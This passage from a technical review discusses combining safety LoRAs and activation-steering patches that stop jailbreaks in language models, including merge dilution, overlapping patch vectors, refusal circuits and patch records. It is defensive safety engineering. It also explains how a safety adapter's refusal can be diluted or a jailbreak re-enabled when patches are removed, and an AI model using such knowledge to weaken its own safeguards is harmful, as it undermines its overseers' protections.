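A LoRA is reversible but not necessarily modular. If a developer removes the safety LoRA but keeps a patch that was built on top of it, the patch acts on activations it wasn't built for. Removing the patch instead leaves the LoRA-trained model exactly as it was before the patch. The most recent addition is therefore always the easiest to remove, while later parts may depend on an older one, such as an early round in Mou and colleagues' successive LoRA repairs.

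### Adding LoRAs together

The simplest way to combine LoRAs is to add their updates together. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) did this with four public LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B, trained for maths, code, medicine and general language tasks. The model's score on GSM8K (grade-school maths) fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. When they halved every update before adding it, the scores were 70.5% and 56.1%. Some of the LoRAs lowered scores on their own, so interference between them explains only part of the loss.

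Halving every update is a poor solution if one is a safety LoRA, since it would probably weaken refusal too. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging a safety adapter with others can dilute its effect, and recommends reporting the worst result over all tasks as well as the average, which could be high even if refusal is lost.

Developers can train LoRAs to be more compatible. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how much each LoRA changes the main directions of the original weights. With one merging method, this cut the average loss after merging from 13.8 to 4.7 points and the share of failed merges from 38% to 4.5%. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) keeps the LoRAs separate and combines their outputs as the model runs, giving more weight to those that seem relevant to the prompt. If a harmful request is disguised, this method might give a safety LoRA too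 little weight.

A change to refusal in one subject area can spread to neighbouring areas even without a merge. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) found this in *PALETTE* when they changed refusal in one area at a time. The change generally spread more with conditional activation steering (CAST) than with a trained adapter.

### Combining activation edits

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) rates ways of adapting a model on eight criteria, using evidence from earlier papers. Three matter most here: specificity (changing the target behavior and little else), composability (combining well with other changes), and reversibility (being easy to undo). A plus means papers commonly demonstrate the property, and a minus means they regularly report its absence. A zero means the evidence is mixed or thin, or the result depends on the task.

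| Method | Specificity | Composability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | − | − | − |
| LoRA | 0 | + | + |
| Steering vectors from average activations | + | 0 | + |
| ReFT and other trained activation edits | + | 0 | + |
| Sparse autoencoder features | + | 0 | + |

Hill expected the activation edits to be the modular part, but LoRA scores higher on composability in these ratings. ReFT's zero reflects a lack of evidence, because few researchers have systematically tested several ReFT edits together. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative rather than definitive, and they also say that combining LoRAs cleanly is still difficult.

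The evidence behind the plus signs for specificity is also weaker than they suggest. For steering vectors, the evidence is mostly that MMLU scores fall only slightly, but *PatchBench* found that a patch can barely affect MMLU and still block many harmless prompts similar to the failure it repairs. For ReFT, the evidence is that a developer can choose which layers and tokens to edit, but this determines where the edit acts, not which behaviors it changes.

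#### Up to four vectors at once

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 steering vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone, rhyme or bullet points. They tuned each vector's layer and strength separately, then applied two vectors at a time in five ways. In the table, the style score measures how strongly the answers express the two styles, compared with using each vector alone. The coherence score measures whether the text still makes sense, and the researchers wanted at least 75. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

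| Way of combining two vectors | Qwen2.5-7B, change in style | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence | Llama-3.1-8B, change in style | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
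| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles. Averaging explains some of this, since it reduces each vector's contribution. But the first two methods don't average, and they produced text that often made little sense. Removing the overlap between vectors did not prevent the loss either, although this method could only remove overlap when both vectors used the same layer.

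Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors while the models wrote emails and summaries. The styles became weaker with each added vector. With four, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2.

The researchers built and tuned single vectors on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and these vectors also worked less reliably in other settings. Many styles came through much more weakly in emails and especially in summaries, while the tweet style became stronger. Different scoring methods in the two settings may account for part of the change. Still, a jailbreak patch built from short requests needs its own test on long documents and other tasks.

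Style vectors often conflict, since a text can't easily be both a screenplay and a list of bullet points. Jailbreak patches are more likely to reinforce each other because most of them push towards refusal, so the main danger of combining them is over-refusal.

#### Two overlapping patches

Suppose one patch pushes activations along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6, at the top of the range that Ball and colleagues usually found between vectors for different classes of jailbreak. Each patch needs a push of 2.0 along its own direction to stop its jailbreak. If the patches have strengths k₁ and k₂, and θ is the angle between them, the total push along the first direction is:

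k₁ + k₂ cos θ

| Patches switched on | Push along the first direction | Push along the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Second, at strength 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Both, at strength 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both, at strength 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First, at strength 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

With both patches on, each push is 60% stronger than necessary, so the model may refuse more harmless requests. The developer can correct this by lowering both strengths to 1.25. But if they later remove the second patch, the push along the first direction falls to 1.25 and the first jailbreak works again.

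Removing the overlap from the second patch doesn't solve the problem. The patch then adds (0, 1.6), which no longer affects the first direction, but by itself it pushes only 1.28 along the second direction. That is too little to stop the jailbreak it targets unless the first patch is also on.

The developer could instead use (2, −1.5) for the first patch and (0, 2.5) for the second. Each then pushes 2.0 along its own direction and has no effect along the other, so the developer can switch them on and off separately. However, both edits are 25% longer, and longer edits tend to do more damage. At a cosine of 0.9, they would have to be more than twice their original length. Adding a third patch could require recalculating the first two, and later layers could still mix the effects.

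Perpendicular directions don't guarantee that trained edits such as LoReFT stay independent, because the change each edit makes depends on the activation it receives. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the LoReFT patch left a harmless request at (4, 0) unchanged, with a refusal score of 2.4. Suppose another patch first adds (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction. This moves the activation to (3.2, 0.6) and keeps the refusal score at 2.4. But the LoReFT patch responds to the larger second number and raises the score to 4.8, so the model refuses the harmless request. A developer who stacks several ReFT edits therefore has to check which features of the activation each edit depends on, as well as the direction in which it changes the activation.

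### How refusal vectors work inside a model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors affect three chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared each model on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in next-token predictions. In each model, a circuit made up of about a tenth of the connections after the steered layer was enough to recover 85% of the effect.

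For two of the models, vectors were made in three ways: from average activations, by training on example answers, and by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. The circuit found for one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

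This helps with inspection, because what a developer learns about one refusal vector may apply to others at the same layer. It is less encouraging for modularity, because if patches made in different ways act through the same circuit, a later change to that circuit could affect them all.

An attention head sets how much to read from each earlier token and copies information from those tokens into the current activation. Steering worked mainly through the copying. It lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average when Cheng and colleagues held the attention scores, which control the reading, at their unsteered values, but 64% when they did the same to the copied information. Removing the vector's direct effect on the feed-forward blocks reduced effectiveness by 45%, so those blocks matter too, but Cheng and colleagues examined them much less closely.

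Each vector kept most of its effect when the researchers set about 85% of its numbers to zero on Gemma 2 2B, 88% on Qwen 3 8B and 96% on Llama 3.2 3B.

#### Reading the vector and reading the circuit

One way to interpret a vector is to list the tokens it would make more likely if the model turned it directly into output. For one trained vector on Gemma, this gave fragments of web addresses and unrelated foreign words. Cheng and colleagues then calculated what a single attention head writes in response to the vector:

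(s ⊙ γ)W_OV

Here, s is the steering vector, γ contains the scaling weights applied before attention, and W_OV is the matrix that determines what the head copies and writes. For one head, the resulting tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The researchers could interpret the circuit but not the vector. They chose the displayed words from each head's top 20, so the full lists are less coherent.

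These words make it plausible that the vector acts through concepts related to refusal. But the head's response to the vector is the same for every prompt, apart from a scaling factor, so it can't show what a developer most needs to predict: which prompts the patch will make the model refuse. The study also covers only refusal, with steering at one layer per model.

### Small edits, located edits and understood edits

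A small edit is easier to store and compare than a large one, but we can't tell what it does from its size. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that a rank-r LoRA may produce a change in activations whose rank is much higher than r. This can happen because the LoRA updates many matrices, and the nonlinear steps between them spread the effect.

Li and Kasneci describe their correction for unsafe steering vectors as interpretable because it removes just one direction. But that direction comes from an optimiser, and a developer can't tell what it represents just from knowing there is only one. Limiting the correction to one direction did help in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where removing a second lowered the ASR by about two more points but cut the vector's intended effect by more than half.

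Testing how a steering vector changes a model's output doesn't identify what the vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows why with a linear approximation. Suppose a matrix J describes how a small change in the activation changes the output. If Ju = 0 for a vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on an activation's first number, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5).

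In their experiments on two models, adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to traits such as politeness and formality. In one case, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar results. This may also mean that neither vector had much effect, since vectors in largely opposite directions should normally push a trait in opposite ways. The mathematical point still matters for patches because J changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors that behave identically on every test prompt can differ on a new one.

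Knowing where an edit acts is different from knowing its effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) estimated which layers of a language model mattered most for recalling a fact, then edited the fact at various layers. After the choice of layer was accounted for, those estimates explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Similarly, Kasliwal and colleagues found that editing even the channels they ranked lowest for refusal made Gemma-3-4B refuse most harmful crime prompts.

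Some measurements help predict effects, such as the cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction. But the relationship varies between models, so a developer has to measure it on each one. Li and colleagues found that, with one attack template, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine went with an additional rise of about 4 points per unit of steering strength on Llama-2-7B and about 19 points on Qwen2.5-32B. These figures are averages over a set of requests, so they don't predict what happens to a particular prompt.

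Other tools try to describe a LoRA from its weights. Many pairs of matrices give the same update, because BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix M, so Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, first convert each update to a standard form. They then train a model to predict what the LoRA does and how well it performs. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a second LoRA that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about how its weights have changed, such as which topic it was trained on. A developer could use these answers to decide what to test, but would still have to check them.

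A developer can measure inspectability by giving someone the patch and its documentation and asking them to predict which of 100 new prompts will change from an answer to a refusal. A second person makes the same predictions knowing only which jailbreak the patch is meant to stop. If both do equally well, examining the patch did not help. This comparison would help to reveal what Ostermann and colleagues warn activation edits can give, "a misleading sense of understanding or control".

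### A record for each patch

Even if nobody fully understands a patch, a developer can record what it is for and how it has performed. The table shows a minimal record for a hypothetical patch.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and number format, with safety LoRA version 3 merged |
| Target failure | Harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks, with 60 saved examples |
| Layer and tokens | Output of layer 15, last token of the prompt |
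| Strength | 0.4, the weakest setting that stopped 90% of a separate tuning set |
| Trigger | Gate score above 0.8, checked once before the answer |
| Tests passed | ASR on new role-play attacks, refusals of similar harmless prompts, general ability |
| Other parts active | Patches 1, 2 and 4, and the JSON formatting vector |

The first item prevents a common mistake. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public LoRAs and found that only 7.5% both matched their declared base model and were large enough to have an effect. When they included a LoRA made for Llama 3 in a merge on Llama 3.1, the loss on GSM8K grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Activation patches can fail in the same way. When Wang and colleagues used Command-V to move a patch between models, it needed fitted maps and still behaved differently on the second model.

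The test results should include the scores, the number of prompts and the judge, so that another developer can repeat the tests. They should also include results with each of the other patches switched off, to show which parts the patch depends on. Changing the LoRA, the number format or another patch makes the results out of date.
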